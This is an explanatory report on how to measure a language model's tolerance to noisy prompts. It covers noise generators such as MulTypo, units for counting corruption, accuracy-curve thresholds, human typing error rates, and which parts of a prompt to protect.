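# Measuring how much prompt noise a language model tolerates before its answer changes

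## What a noise-tolerance test measures

A noise-tolerance test measures how much damage a written question can take before a language model stops answering it correctly. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and the text a user gives it is called the prompt. To run the test, an experimenter collects prompts with known answers, corrupts them by increasing amounts, and records the point at which the model stops answering correctly. The damage is artificial, but Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) point out in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* that everyday text also reaches these systems with spelling mistakes and errors from scanning and speech-recognition software.

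For example, a test might use an arithmetic problem with 60 letters. A program picks letters at random and replaces each with a different one, leaving digits, spaces and punctuation unchanged.

| Letters replaced | Prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 of 60 (0%) | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. How many rolls remain? |
| 6 of 60 (10%) | A bakqr fills 4 trays wivh 6 rolls eacn and sells 15 rolks. Hoz many rolls remtin? |
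| 30 of 60 (50%) | A bxkqr fvlzs 4 ptaqs wgjh 6 rmldk ezcu wnd sxlpb 15 hocls. Hyw mkcy gqlws rjmvpx? |

The answer is 9. Most readers will understand the 10 per cent version with little trouble. The 50 per cent version is close to gibberish, but its three numbers are still legible. Anyone who has done enough school arithmetic might guess 4 × 6 − 15 and be right.

At each noise level, the experimenter records the corrupted prompt, the amount of corruption with its unit (here, the share of letters), and the model's full reply. The experimenter then extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct answer and with the model's answer to the clean prompt. A single problem provides weak evidence, because random corruption may garble the word "sells" in one copy and leave it intact in the next. A usable test therefore includes many problems, preferably with several randomly corrupted copies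 of each.

### Tokens, and what one wrong letter does to them

Most language models receive a prompt as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list, rather than as individual letters. A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and passes the model a number for each one. The list is usually based on frequency counts. A common method, byte-pair encoding, merges the pairs of characters that occur together most often in a large text sample, then keeps merging the results until the list reaches a set size. Frequent words end up with their own tokens, while the tokenizer has to build rare strings from shorter ones.

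A single typo can matter more to a model than to a human reader because it can change how the tokenizer splits a word. "Baker" may well be one token, while "bakqr" is a rare string and breaks into fragments that have little to do with baking. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "apple" with its letters shuffled into "apepl", which a tokenizer may cut into "ap", "e" and "pl".

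Fragments alone do modest harm, provided that all the letters are still there. Zhuo and colleagues tested this by leaving the text unchanged and altering only how it was split into tokens. They used GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and fed every character to the model as a separate token. Accuracy fell from 94.1 to 91.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B, an openly available model from Alibaba, and from 93.6 to 88.3 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Random cuts in the middle of words lowered both models' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

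Noise seems harder to tolerate when the tokenizer merges it with real letters. When the same researchers inserted one capital A after every character, Qwen3-30B fell to 3.2 per cent, lower than with two A's after every character. They attribute this to the tokenizer combining the single A's with neighbouring letters into single tokens. When they forced it to split the text character by character, one A no longer produced a lower score than two.

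Protected tokens are parts of the prompt that the noise may not change, because changing them would change the task or its correct answer. The digits in the baker's problem are protected. If the program turned 15 into 16, the correct answer would become 8, and a model that read the prompt perfectly would be marked wrong.

### The accuracy curve and its threshold

Suppose an experimenter runs a few hundred problems like the baker's through one model and gets the following results. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

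| Noise level (letters replaced) | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 94% | 91% | 80% | 61% | 43% | 24% | 13% | 10% |

The noise level is the amount of corruption applied to the prompt, always given with its unit. An accuracy curve plots accuracy against noise level for one model, one task set and one noise family (one way of corrupting text, such as replacing or shuffling letters). Clean accuracy is the share of tasks the model answers correctly with no noise, here 94 per cent.

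At the far right, the program has replaced every letter, so the words carry almost no information. The model still gets 10 per cent right, using the surviving digits and the kinds of questions common in school problems. This is the guessing floor, the accuracy that remains when the corruptible text carries no information.

The comprehension threshold is the noise level at which accuracy lies midway between clean accuracy and the guessing floor. The midpoint here is (94 + 10) / 2 = 52 per cent. The curve passes through 52 somewhere between the 30 per cent noise level, where accuracy is 61, and the 40 per cent level, where it is 43. On a straight line between those points the crossing comes at 30 + 10 × (61 − 52) / (61 − 43) = 35, so the threshold is 35 per cent of letters replaced. (In practice one would fit a smooth curve through all the points.)

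The midpoint rule is better than a fixed threshold of 50 per cent correct because it adjusts for both a model's accuracy on clean prompts and the score that guessing would earn. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model that Zhuo and colleagues tested, solves only 59.0 per cent of the clean GSM8K problems, so it would reach the fixed threshold after losing nine points, while a model that starts at 94 per cent would have to lose 44. The fixed threshold also ignores the 25 per cent that blind guessing earns on multiple-choice questions with four options. Even with the midpoint rule, "comprehension" is only a label, because the experimenter observes correct answers and infers understanding from them.

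### Redundancy, and the tests people took first

Damaged text is readable at all because written language contains more letters than it strictly needs. Claude Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, put a number on the surplus. He measured the information in a text by its entropy, the average number of binary digits per letter that the most efficient code would require. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, the figure would be log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. English falls well below that, because U nearly always follows Q and H often follows T, and because words and phrases constrain what can come next. Redundancy is the shortfall as a share of the maximum:

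redundancy = 1 − (actual entropy / maximum entropy)

Shannon had earlier counted patterns up to about eight letters long and estimated an entropy of 2.3 bits per letter, which makes English roughly half redundant. To account for longer patterns, he had a human reader guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and told the reader the right letter after each miss. In one passage of 129 characters, including spaces, the reader guessed 89 correctly, or 69 per cent. The misses fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. From such experiments, with up to 100 letters of context, Shannon estimated the entropy at about one bit per letter and the redundancy at roughly 75 per cent.

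That figure does not mean a reader can do without three letters in four, because Shannon's guesser always had a perfect copy of all the preceding text, whereas the reader of a noisy prompt has damage on both sides of every gap. Redundancy is also spread unevenly. A reader can immediately correct "rolks" from the words around it, but could not recover a corrupted 15 from the rest of the baker's problem.

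Restoring damaged text is closer to the modern test than guessing ahead is, and Shannon also used it to check his earlier estimate. If people can restore a passage that has lost half its letters, its redundancy must exceed 50 per cent. In one such exercise, six people recovered on average 93 per cent of the saying "fact is stranger than fiction" from little more than its consonants, though a stock phrase is about the easiest material to restore. Psychologists took the method further during the 1950s. In 1954 Chapanis published a study of how people reconstruct abbreviated printed messages, and in 1957 Miller and Friedman published one on what they called mutilated English.

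The closest precedent for a noise threshold comes from hearing research. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association traces the clinical measurement of speech thresholds to word lists that Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory developed in the 1940s. When speech is tested in noise, the speech reception threshold is the signal-to-noise ratio (the level of the speech relative to the noise, in decibels) at which a listener recognises half the sentences. In *Binaural audio frontend processing for cochlear implants* (2025), participants repeated 30 sentences aloud for each measurement, and a sentence counted only if every word was right. *A Statistical Method for the Analysis of Speech Intelligibility Tests* explains that such scores typically form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the signal-to-noise ratio. *Measuring Speech Intelligibility with Romanian Synthetic Unpredictable Sentences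 in Normal Hearing* describes the curve with two numbers, the 50 per cent point and the slope at that point. The slope would also be useful in tests of language models, because two models with the same threshold can differ in how suddenly they fail.

Hearing researchers can use a simple 50 per cent rule because their curves run from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. Guessing helps very little when a listener has to repeat a whole sentence, and even less when the sentence is unpredictable.

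*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) applied the same kind of curve to neural networks. It plotted the quality of German-to-English translation against the percentage of German words altered, and found that even small amounts of noise did substantial damage. Quality was measured with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. One system scored 34.79 on clean text. Swapping one pair of inner letters in every word of four or more letters lowered the score to 9.25, and scrambling every word completely lowered it to 1.02. By contrast, a native German speaker translated a passage of scrambled words without trouble, though this comparison rests on one person and one passage.

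Belinkov and Bisk also tried repairing the text before translation. They inserted real human misspellings, accepted the first suggestion from Google's spell-checker every time, and passed the text to Google Translate. The repair raised the German score from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 for clean text, but slightly lowered the Czech score. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that systems trained on artificially corrupted text regained between 20 per cent (Czech) and 50 per cent (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors. Tolerance therefore depends on what a system was trained on as well as on how much redundancy the text offers.

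Scrambled letters are less of an obstacle than they were in 2017, at least for the strongest models. Zhuo and colleagues shuffled the letters of every English word longer than two letters in the GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, still solved 90.4 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent on clean text. Its accuracy never fell near the midpoint of the curve, so the model has no measurable threshold for this kind of noise. It solved only 16.0 per cent when the researchers instead gave each of the same words four typing errors: a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion.

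### Wording, task and answer

"Tolerating" noise can mean at least three things: the model still recovers the original wording, still solves the task, or still gives the same answer. Experiments that look alike often measure different ones.

A hearing test measures only whether the listener caught the wording, since they just have to repeat the sentence. The equivalent for a language model is to ask it for a clean copy of the damaged prompt. Singh and colleagues tested models less directly, by comparing the lists of numbers that a model uses internally to represent a clean text and its corrupted version. They used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. When they applied one kind of corruption to learners' essays, the similarity averaged 0.98 for an OpenAI model and 0.50 for a Llama model. The method needs no task or answer key, but their corruptions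 included swapping words for their antonyms, so a high similarity does not guarantee that the meaning has survived.

The accuracy curve shows how often the model solves the task. It doesn't show how often the model recovers the original wording, and a model can do one without the other. Zhuo and colleagues inserted one invisible character after every visible one in the GSM8K problems, then sorted Qwen3-30B's replies by whether the model first wrote out a clean version of the question.

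| What the reply contained | Share of all replies | Correct answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean copy | 22.4% | 93% |
| A clean copy with errors or omissions | 44.9% | 28% |
| No clean copy | 32.7% | 33% |

Replies with an accurate copy of the problem usually had the correct answer, but more than half of all correct answers came from replies without one. In some of those, the model may have recovered the problem without writing it down. The shares are also approximate because Qwen3-30B sorted the replies. When told explicitly to remove the noise, the model produced an accurate copy in 82.2 per cent of replies but still got about a quarter of those problems wrong.

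An answer flip is a change from the answer the model gave to the clean prompt, whether or not either answer is correct, so counting flips doesn't require an answer key. Suppose a model answers 39 to the clean baker's problem, because it added the 15 rolls instead of subtracting them, and gives the correct answer, 9, to the noisy version. The answer has flipped, and accuracy has gone up. If the model answers 39 both times, its answer is stable but wrong. Flip counts and accuracy can differ widely over a whole task set. If noise makes five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct in a set of 100 problems, ten answers have flipped but accuracy is unchanged.

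## Kinds of noise and how to count it

To measure a noise threshold, an experimenter needs a program that corrupts the prompt (a noise generator) and a unit for counting the corruption. Both choices affect the result. Tran (2026) points out in *perturber*, an IBM Research paper on a software library of text corruptions, that researchers tend to write their own generators for each study, and that small differences between the generators make the results hard to compare. The library has 68 corruptions in 11 families.

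The table shows how much noise can vary by applying five kinds to the first sentence of the baker's problem: random letter replacement, keyboard typos, shuffled letters, invisible characters and deleted words. The sentence has 59 characters, including 42 letters in ten words (not counting the numerals). Keyboard typos appear twice because two research groups have built very different versions.

| Noise | Result |
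|---|---|
| None | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. |
| Random replacement of 6 letters | A bakqr filcs 4 trays wivh 6 rolls eacn and spllz 15 rolls. |
| Keyboard typos, 4 in all (MulTypo) | A baker fils 4 trasy with 6 rollks each and sella 15 rolls. |
| Keyboard typos, 4 edits in each of 3 words (Typo-Method) | A b3amr fills 4 tuors with 6 rolls each and skvls 15 rolls. |
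| Letters shuffled in every word of 3 or more letters | A karbe llifs 4 sytar htiw 6 slorl ceah nda lesls 15 orsll. |
| An invisible character after every visible one | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. (looks unchanged) |
| Deletion of 3 words | A baker 4 trays 6 rolls and sells 15 rolls. |

### What each generator destroys

Random letter replacement is the simplest kind of noise. The program replaces each letter, with probability p, with one of the other 25. It does this independently for each letter, so the number of replacements varies from copy to copy. At p = 15 per cent, a sentence with 42 letters has 6.3 replaced on average, but one copy might have four replaced and another nine. Fixing the number of replacements in advance, as in the table, avoids this variation. A program that draws from all 26 letters will sometimes put the original back, so its true noise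 level is slightly below p.

The information lost can be estimated in bits. At the theoretical maximum of 4.7 bits per letter, a five-letter word carries 23.5. Random replacement then destroys, per letter,

H(p) + p log₂ 25, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The H(p) term is the cost of not knowing which letters are wrong, and the other term is the cost of not knowing what the wrong ones used to be. At p = 30 per cent they come to 0.88 and 1.39 bits, or 2.27 together, which is 48 per cent of what the letter carried. Had the program left a visible blank in place of each letter it removed, the loss would have been only 30 per cent, because the reader would know where the gaps were. For a five-letter word the loss from replacement is 11.4 bits. (Real words carry much less because English is redundant, so these figures are only good for comparing one generator with another.)

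Keyboard typos destroy less information per edit than random replacement, because the wrong letter is usually next to the right one on the keyboard. For example, "sella" is recognizable as "sells" because A and S are adjacent. A swap, such as "trasy" for "trays", keeps all the letters, while a deletion removes one and leaves no sign of where it was. Like random replacement, all these edits tend to break a familiar word into several tokens.

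The Typo-Method of Zhuo and colleagues is much harsher. In each word it selects, it deletes an inner letter, replaces a character with a similar one, swaps two neighbouring characters and inserts a random letter, in that order. It might turn "baker" into "baer", then "ba3r", "b3ar" and finally "b3amr". The substitutes include digits that look like letters, so the method can add a stray 3 to an arithmetic problem without changing the problem's own numbers.

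Shuffling the letters of a word changes only their order. Five different letters have 120 possible orders, so a complete shuffle loses at most log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits. That is well below the 11.4 bits lost to 30 per cent replacement, even though the shuffled sentence looks worse to a person. Shuffling can still make a word ambiguous: "karbe" could be "baker", "brake" or "break", and a reader can tell which only from the rest of the sentence. A random shuffle can also return the original word, which happens to "and" one time in six on average unless the program prevents it. The tokenizer splits most shuffled words into fragments, as with "apepl", and a fragment may contain letters that were not adjacent in the original.

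Invisible characters destroy no information. Zhuo and colleagues used variation selectors, a set of 256 Unicode characters that normally adjust how the preceding symbol looks but leave ordinary letters unchanged on screen. They inserted one, two or three after every visible character, including spaces. A one-line program could strip them out and restore the exact original. The selectors do damage only by changing the tokenization. "The" goes from one token to six, because t, h and e become separate tokens, each followed by a noise token. With one selector per character, the baker's sentence grows from 59 characters to 118, and with three it grows to 236. The experimenter should also report how many different selectors they draw from, because Zhuo and colleagues found that a varied set does more harm than one selector repeated.

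Word deletion, by contrast, leaves the surviving words spelled correctly and split into their usual tokens, so the prompt gets shorter and looks cleaner than any other noisy version. But it removes all the information in each deleted word, 23.5 bits for a five-letter word, and nothing marks where the word stood. In the table's last row, a reader can no longer tell whether the baker put six rolls on each tray or six on all four together. Tran's library includes a milder version that drops only stop words, which are small function words such as "the" and "of". Even that is risky in arithmetic, where "each" can determine whether to multiply.

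### The MulTypo algorithm

MulTypo is an algorithm designed to imitate the typos people make on a physical keyboard. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built it for twelve languages, using the keyboard layout of each. The user supplies a text and a typo rate.

1. It multiplies the typo rate by the number of words and rounds to the nearest whole number. The baker's sentence has 13 words if the numerals count, so a rate of 30 per cent gives 3.9, or four typos.
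2. It draws a word, with probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. It skips one-letter words and a protected list of numbers.
3. It draws a position within the word. The first letter has weight 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the letters in between spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.2.
4. It draws one of four operations. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a probability of 28.25 per cent, and insertion has 15.25 per cent.
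5. It checks the result. If the edit is impossible, changes nothing or undoes an earlier typo, the algorithm tries a different operation on the same word.
6. It halves the weight of the word it has just damaged and returns to step 2, until it has made all the typos or reached a limit on retries.

The square root makes longer words more likely to be hit, but less than in proportion to their length. A 16-letter word is only twice as likely to be hit as a four-letter one. The baker's sentence has nine eligible words, and their weights add up to 19.15, so "baker" (weight √5, or 2.24) has an 11.7 per cent chance of getting the first typo and "and" (√3, or 1.73) has a 9.0 per cent chance. If "baker" gets the first typo, its weight falls to 1.12 and its chance of getting the next one falls to 6.2 per cent. A word can still be hit twice, but less often than with fixed weights.

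The position weights reflect earlier findings that typing errors seldom fall on the first letter. In a five-letter word, the chances of an error falling on each letter, from first to last, are 0, 17, 22, 28 and 33 per cent. This weighting probably leaves the text easier to read than random replacement, which damages the first letter as often as any other.

Replacement and insertion use only the keys directly to the left and right on the same row. Transposition swaps two neighbouring characters only if different hands would type them under the standard ten-finger system. For example, "trays" can become "trasy" but not "tarys", because the left hand types both R and A. The algorithm can also swap the last letter of a word with the following space. In one of the paper's German examples, "der Teile" becomes "de rTeile", so a single typo damages two words.

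Zhao and colleagues tested whether MulTypo's typos look natural by asking at least 15 participants per language to label the typos in each test sentence natural or unnatural. They took 30 sentences per language from a translation dataset and corrupted 15 with MulTypo and 15 with a naive generator that used the same four operations but ignored the keyboard layout. Each set had five sentences each at typo rates of 10, 40 and 70 per cent.

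| Language | MulTypo sentences judged natural (of 15) | Naive sentences judged natural (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 |
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 |
| French | 9.60 | 6.67 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 |

MulTypo scored significantly higher in eleven of the twelve languages, with Arabic the exception. Both generators looked less natural as the typo rate rose.

The test shows that the keyboard rules help, but not that readers would mistake MulTypo's errors for human ones. English readers still called a third of its sentences unnatural, and the test included no sentences with real human typos for comparison. Some of the judges also had only a basic command of the language, including eight of the 15 for Armenian. The choice of generator still affects measured thresholds, because models tend to lose more accuracy to naive typos than to MulTypo's at the same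 typo rate.

### Why "30 per cent noise" has no single meaning

A noise level of 30 per cent may refer to letters, words or typos per word, and these are very different amounts of damage. The conversion from letters to words is simple for independent replacement. Each letter survives with probability 1 − p, so a word of L letters survives intact with probability

(1 − p)^L.

| Letters replaced | 3-letter words intact | 5-letter words intact | 8-letter words intact |
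|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 15% | 61% | 44% | 27% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 6% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |

Replacing 30 per cent of letters therefore damages 83 per cent of five-letter words. The program would have to replace only about 7 per cent of letters to damage 30 per cent of those words. The invented model in the previous section had a comprehension threshold of 35 per cent of letters, which leaves only about one five-letter word in nine intact. Longer words are more likely to be damaged, and they often carry more of the meaning than words like "and" or "the".

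Suppose now that several experimenters each apply "30 per cent noise" to a text of 100 five-letter words, all of them eligible for damage.

| Generator set to 30% | Edits applied | Words damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter replacement | about 150 letters replaced | about 83 |
| Typo-Method | 120 (four in each chosen word) | 30 |
| MulTypo | 30 | about 28 |
| Shuffling | 30 words reordered, no letters lost | up to 30 |
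| Word deletion | 150 letters removed, plus spaces | 30 |

MulTypo damages slightly fewer than 30 words because a few of them take two typos. The two kinds of keyboard typo differ much more. MulTypo makes only 70 edits in this text at 70 per cent, the harshest setting that Zhao and colleagues used. The Typo-Method makes 120 edits, in fewer words, at 30 per cent, the mildest setting that Zhuo and colleagues used. Plotting both sets of results on one axis labelled "typo rate" would make one group's models look far more fragile than the other's, though much of the difference could come from the generators.

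Studies also differ in which words they count when applying the percentage. Zhuo and colleagues count only words of three or more letters that contain nothing but English letters, so their 100 per cent setting leaves "a", "of" and every number unchanged. MulTypo multiplies its rate by the total number of words, including protected ones, but places all the typos in the unprotected words. In a text full of numbers, the ordinary words therefore receive typos at a higher rate than the stated one.

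### How many errors people actually make

Measured human error rates give these scales a realistic starting point. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, a forum post about typos in coding tasks, puts the human typo rate at about 3 per cent but gives no source. Better data comes from *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, in which Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) recorded 168,960 volunteers as they each copied 15 English sentences on physical keyboards. On average, 1.17 per cent of characters in the finished text were wrong, and 90 per cent of people stayed below 2.66 per cent.

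People make more typing errors than they leave in the text. In the same study, 6.3 per cent of all keypresses were on Backspace or Delete. The researchers also analysed 783 of the typists in more detail, counting both corrected and uncorrected errors. They found wrong letters at a rate of 1.65 per cent, missing letters at 0.80 per cent and extra letters at 0.67 per cent, which add up to 3.1 per cent. The forum post's figure thus looks about right for the errors people make while typing, but more than double the rate of errors left in the text they send, which are the only ones a language model receives.

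People leave more errors when they type on phones. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019) gave the same task to 37,370 people on their own phones, with autocorrection and word prediction allowed, and found that 2.34 per cent of characters in the finished text were wrong. At that rate, a person copying the whole baker's problem would leave about two errors, compared with one on a desktop keyboard. The version near the start of this report, with 10 per cent of its letters replaced, has six errors.

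The volunteers in both studies came from a typing-test website and were asked to type quickly and accurately. They copied correct text, so the data includes little evidence about words that people don't know how to spell. Someone typing a hurried question to a chatbot may well leave more errors. Still, an average error rate of 1 to 2.5 per cent of characters is a much better starting point than an unsourced 3 per cent.

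If errors were independent, these rates would damage about 6 per cent of five-letter words on a desktop keyboard and 11 per cent on a phone. Assuming five letters and a space per word, and counting a swap as two character edits, MulTypo's 10 per cent setting changes about 2.1 per cent of characters, which is between the desktop and phone averages. The 40 and 70 per cent settings change about 9 and 15 per cent of characters. They are useful for finding where a model breaks down, but almost everyone leaves far fewer errors in a finished sentence.

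The next table compares MulTypo's mix of errors with the mix found in typing studies. It leaves out MulTypo's transpositions because the studies have no separate category for them.

| Type of error | MulTypo | Desktop keyboard | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | 39% | 53% | 56% |
| Missing letter | 39% | 26% | 33% |
| Extra letter | 21% | 21% | 11% |

MulTypo seems to produce too many missing letters and too few wrong ones. Wrong letters are the most common error in both the desktop and phone columns, though the comparison is rough because only the desktop column includes errors that people later corrected.

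### Three counts to report together

Experimenters should report character edit distance, the share of words affected, and the increase in token count, because no single unit describes all the noise generators fairly.

The edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the clean text into the noisy one. It can be smaller than the number of edits the generator made. The Typo-Method made four edits to turn "baker" into "b3amr", but three replacements would have been enough. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text gives a percentage. Both typing studies calculated their error rates this way, so the percentage can be compared directly with human typing. These are the counts for the corrupted sentences at the start of this section.

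| Noise | Edit distance | Words hit | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 6 (10%) | 5 of 10 | rises |
| MulTypo | 5 (8%) | 4 of 10 | rises |
| Typo-Method | 8 (14%) | 3 of 10 | rises |
| Shuffling | 30 (51%) | 9 of 10 | rises |
| Invisible characters | 59 (50%) | 10 of 10 | rises several times over |
| Word deletion | 16 (27%) | 3 of 10 | falls |

Edit distance alone would rank shuffling and invisible characters as the joint worst noise here, although shuffling keeps every letter and invisible characters leave the original text intact. It also can't separate damage from careful rewording. Tran measured a median distance of 52 per cent for rewrites by a language model, which a second model rated as generally keeping the meaning. The percentage also depends on which text's length is the denominator. Three invisible characters after each visible one give a distance of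 75 per cent of the longer text, but 300 per cent of the original.

The share of words changed shows whether the noise is spread out or concentrated. The Typo-Method and random replacement have similar edit distances in the table, but the Typo-Method leaves seven words intact, and a model can use those to work out the other three.

To measure token growth, the experimenter tokenizes the clean and noisy texts with the tested model's tokenizer and divides the noisy count by the clean one. The same corrupted prompt can give different figures for two models, so token growth works poorly as the horizontal axis of an accuracy curve, but it may help to explain why one model's curve falls sooner. It doesn't explain every failure, since Tran shows cases in which replacing a word with one that people often confuse with it turned a correct answer into a wrong one without changing the number of tokens.

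Repeating the test also requires the generator's settings and its random seed, the number that makes a program produce the same "random" choices each time. If the noise combines several corruptions, the report should also give their order, because it can change the result. In Tran's example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words produces "HelloWorld", while joining them first produces "Helloworld".

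## Choosing which parts of the prompt to protect

However well the noise generator is documented, a corrupted item is valid only if its original answer is still correct. For example, one problem reads, "Alex tutors every day for 2 weeks and charges €12 per day. How much does she earn?" The answer is 14 × 12, or €168. If a typo turns 12 into 13, the correct answer becomes €182. An experimenter who still expects €168 would mark a model wrong for reading the prompt correctly. A model that had memorised the original problem might get credit for replying "€168", so neither result would be evidence about comprehension.

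Letters can do the same damage when a typo forms another real word. Suppose a prompt reads "The museum is now open on Mondays. Is it open on Mondays?" Replacing the W in "now" with a T gives "not", and the right answer changes from yes to no. As Tran points out, a model may treat such an error as intended text instead of noise. A careful human would do the same, because nothing in the sentence looks wrong. Random replacement rarely causes this error. With 10 per cent of letters replaced, about one "now" in 300 becomes "not". But a test with thousands of corrupted prompts will probably contain a few such cases.

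Noise may make a question unreadable, but it must not turn it into a different question. If noise has wiped out most of a problem's letters, perhaps nobody could work out the answer, but no other answer has become correct. The test is supposed to record failures on such items.

Researchers often state the condition more loosely. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes its changes as preserving the intended meaning of a prompt.

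The right standard is the question as it reads in the corrupted text, not the question the writer intended, because a reader can't know that someone who typed 13 meant 12.

Experiments with other aims may not need to protect any part of the prompt. The 2026 paper *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* tries to make ChatGPT and Gemini fail on 164 questions by swapping characters for look-alikes, and needed to change only about three characters per attempt on average. One swap that it calls effective replaces a "2" with a character that looks like "7". This suits the paper's aim of causing wrong answers, but a model that then calculates with 7 has read the altered prompt correctly.

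### What a small edit can change

A noise generator should be unable to make the edits listed in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), which had a large Llama model insert errors into partly written solutions to maths problems. The model's instructions suggested changing a number, switching an operator, moving a decimal point, inverting a fraction, or replacing "per hour" with "per minute". They also suggested turning "60% of" into "60% more than", which changes the result for 5 dollars from 3 dollars to 8.

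The next table adds some that matter outside arithmetic. Each takes a single character.

| Part of the prompt | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | €12 per day | €13 per day |
| Number words | eighty chairs | eight chairs |
| Decimal points and signs | 1.5 litres | 15 litres |
| Units | 5 kg | 5 g |
| Negations | is not open | is now open |
| Quantifiers | none of the 20 seats | nine of the 20 seats |
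| Names | How old is Pat? | How old is Pam? |
| Option labels | B. Paris | D. Paris |
| Code | total += i | total += j |
| Output format | Answer in cm | Answer in mm |

Names need protection only when the answer depends on them. In a word problem about Alex's earnings, changing "Alex" to "Alqx" doesn't affect the correct answer. But if Pat is 6 and Pam is 9, changing one letter of the name in the question changes which age is correct. Option labels also need protection, because a corrupted label can leave a multiple-choice question with two Ds and no B.

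How much protection a prompt needs also depends on the noise generator. Replacing random letters will almost never turn "per hour" into "per minute", but a program that substitutes related words easily could. Deleting words can remove "not" and leave a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Shuffling letters can turn "three" into "there", but it can't turn any number word from one to twenty into another, so it makes the number hard to read rather than wrong. Shuffling digits would be much worse, since 12 would become 21 half the time.

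The words that most need protection are the ones that noise could plausibly turn into something else. Protecting every word that matters would leave little to test, and the surviving text might reveal the task. A word like "half" can be scrambled into "hfla" because a reader who decodes it can still solve the problem, and failing to decode it is a failure of reading.

### Corrupting the instruction, the data or both

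Most test prompts combine an instruction, such as "Answer the question below with one letter", with data, such as the question itself. Noise in the data tests whether a model can read damaged text, while noise in the instruction tests whether it can still tell what to do. In practice, someone who types a hurried request above a pasted article makes typos only in the instruction. A company that feeds scanned letters into a fixed prompt gets errors only in the data. A student who types out a whole homework problem can make typos in either part.

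Corrupting the whole prompt makes failures hard to interpret, especially when the instruction sets the format of the answer. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave models multiple-choice questions with an instruction to return only the answer. They scored the first token of each reply and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as wrong. If typos had garbled the instruction, a model that knew the answer but began with "The correct option is" would have been marked wrong. The researchers avoided this by leaving the instruction clean.

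An experimenter interested in both kinds of noise can run the same problems three times, with noise in the data, in the instruction, and in both, and report a curve for each. The line that sets the output format should stay clean in all three runs. The instruction is usually identical across the whole test, so the experimenter should corrupt it anew for each item. Otherwise, a single unlucky typo could affect every result.

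The boundary between instructions and data isn't always clear. In the tutoring problem, "How much does she earn?" is a kind of instruction, but it is also part of the problem. Studies of arithmetic generally treat such questions as data and corrupt them along with the rest of the problem.

### How published tests draw the line

Zhao and colleagues protect numbers in MulTypo with a list of strings for each language. The English list has the ten digits and most basic number words, from "zero" to "billion". They acknowledge this makes the noise slightly less realistic, since people do mistype numbers, but they want the results to reflect robustness to typos rather than altered values. They also keep typos out of the task instructions so the noise doesn't change the task.

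The list omits "half", "quarter", "third", "twice" and "not". The paper's first example is a problem about a 1000-piece jigsaw puzzle in which Poppy places a quarter of the pieces and her mother places a third of the rest. The answer, 500, depends on both fractions, and the generator can damage either one.

In other places the list protects too much. MulTypo skips any word that matches or contains a listed string. This is useful for "fourteen" and "sixty", which aren't on the list but contain "four" and "six". But it also skips "phone" and "money" because they contain "one", "often" and "sentence" because they contain "ten", and "weight" because it contains "eight". "None" does need protection, but it is skipped only because it happens to contain "one".

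The same thing happens in other languages, though probably to different extents. The French list includes "un" and "mille", so the rule protects "lundi" (Monday) and "famille" (family). In German, "acht" protects "Nacht" (night). Because MulTypo's typo count includes protected words, every word it skips by accident means more typos in the others. Some of the differences it finds between languages could come from this rule.

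The documentation for *MULTYPO*, the software published by cisnlp, shows a setting for the built-in list and a way to register a custom one. Its sample output leaves "sentence" and "one" untouched, while four of the other eight words have typos. That fits the rule, but it would happen by chance about one time in three. Adding "not" to a custom list would also protect "another" and "nothing" if the software also matches it inside longer words. Matching only whole words would be safer, with compounds such as "fourteen" listed separately.

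Jain and colleagues protect whole regions of the prompt instead of listing words to protect. They mainly study how a model responds when the same text is split into different tokens, and they use typos as a comparison. In maths and multiple-choice questions, they add typos only to the problem text. In programming tasks, they add them only to the docstring, the plain-language description at the top of a Python function. They leave the function's name, inputs and indentation unchanged so that broken code can't cause a failure.

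Within those regions, their generator changes only letters, replacing one with a neighbouring key or doubling it. It therefore leaves digits intact, but it can alter number words and variable names. For example, one of their programming tasks asks for the even digits between two integers called a and b, and a typo could turn "between a and b" into "between s and b". The researchers list a genuine change of meaning among the ways a typo can affect a model.

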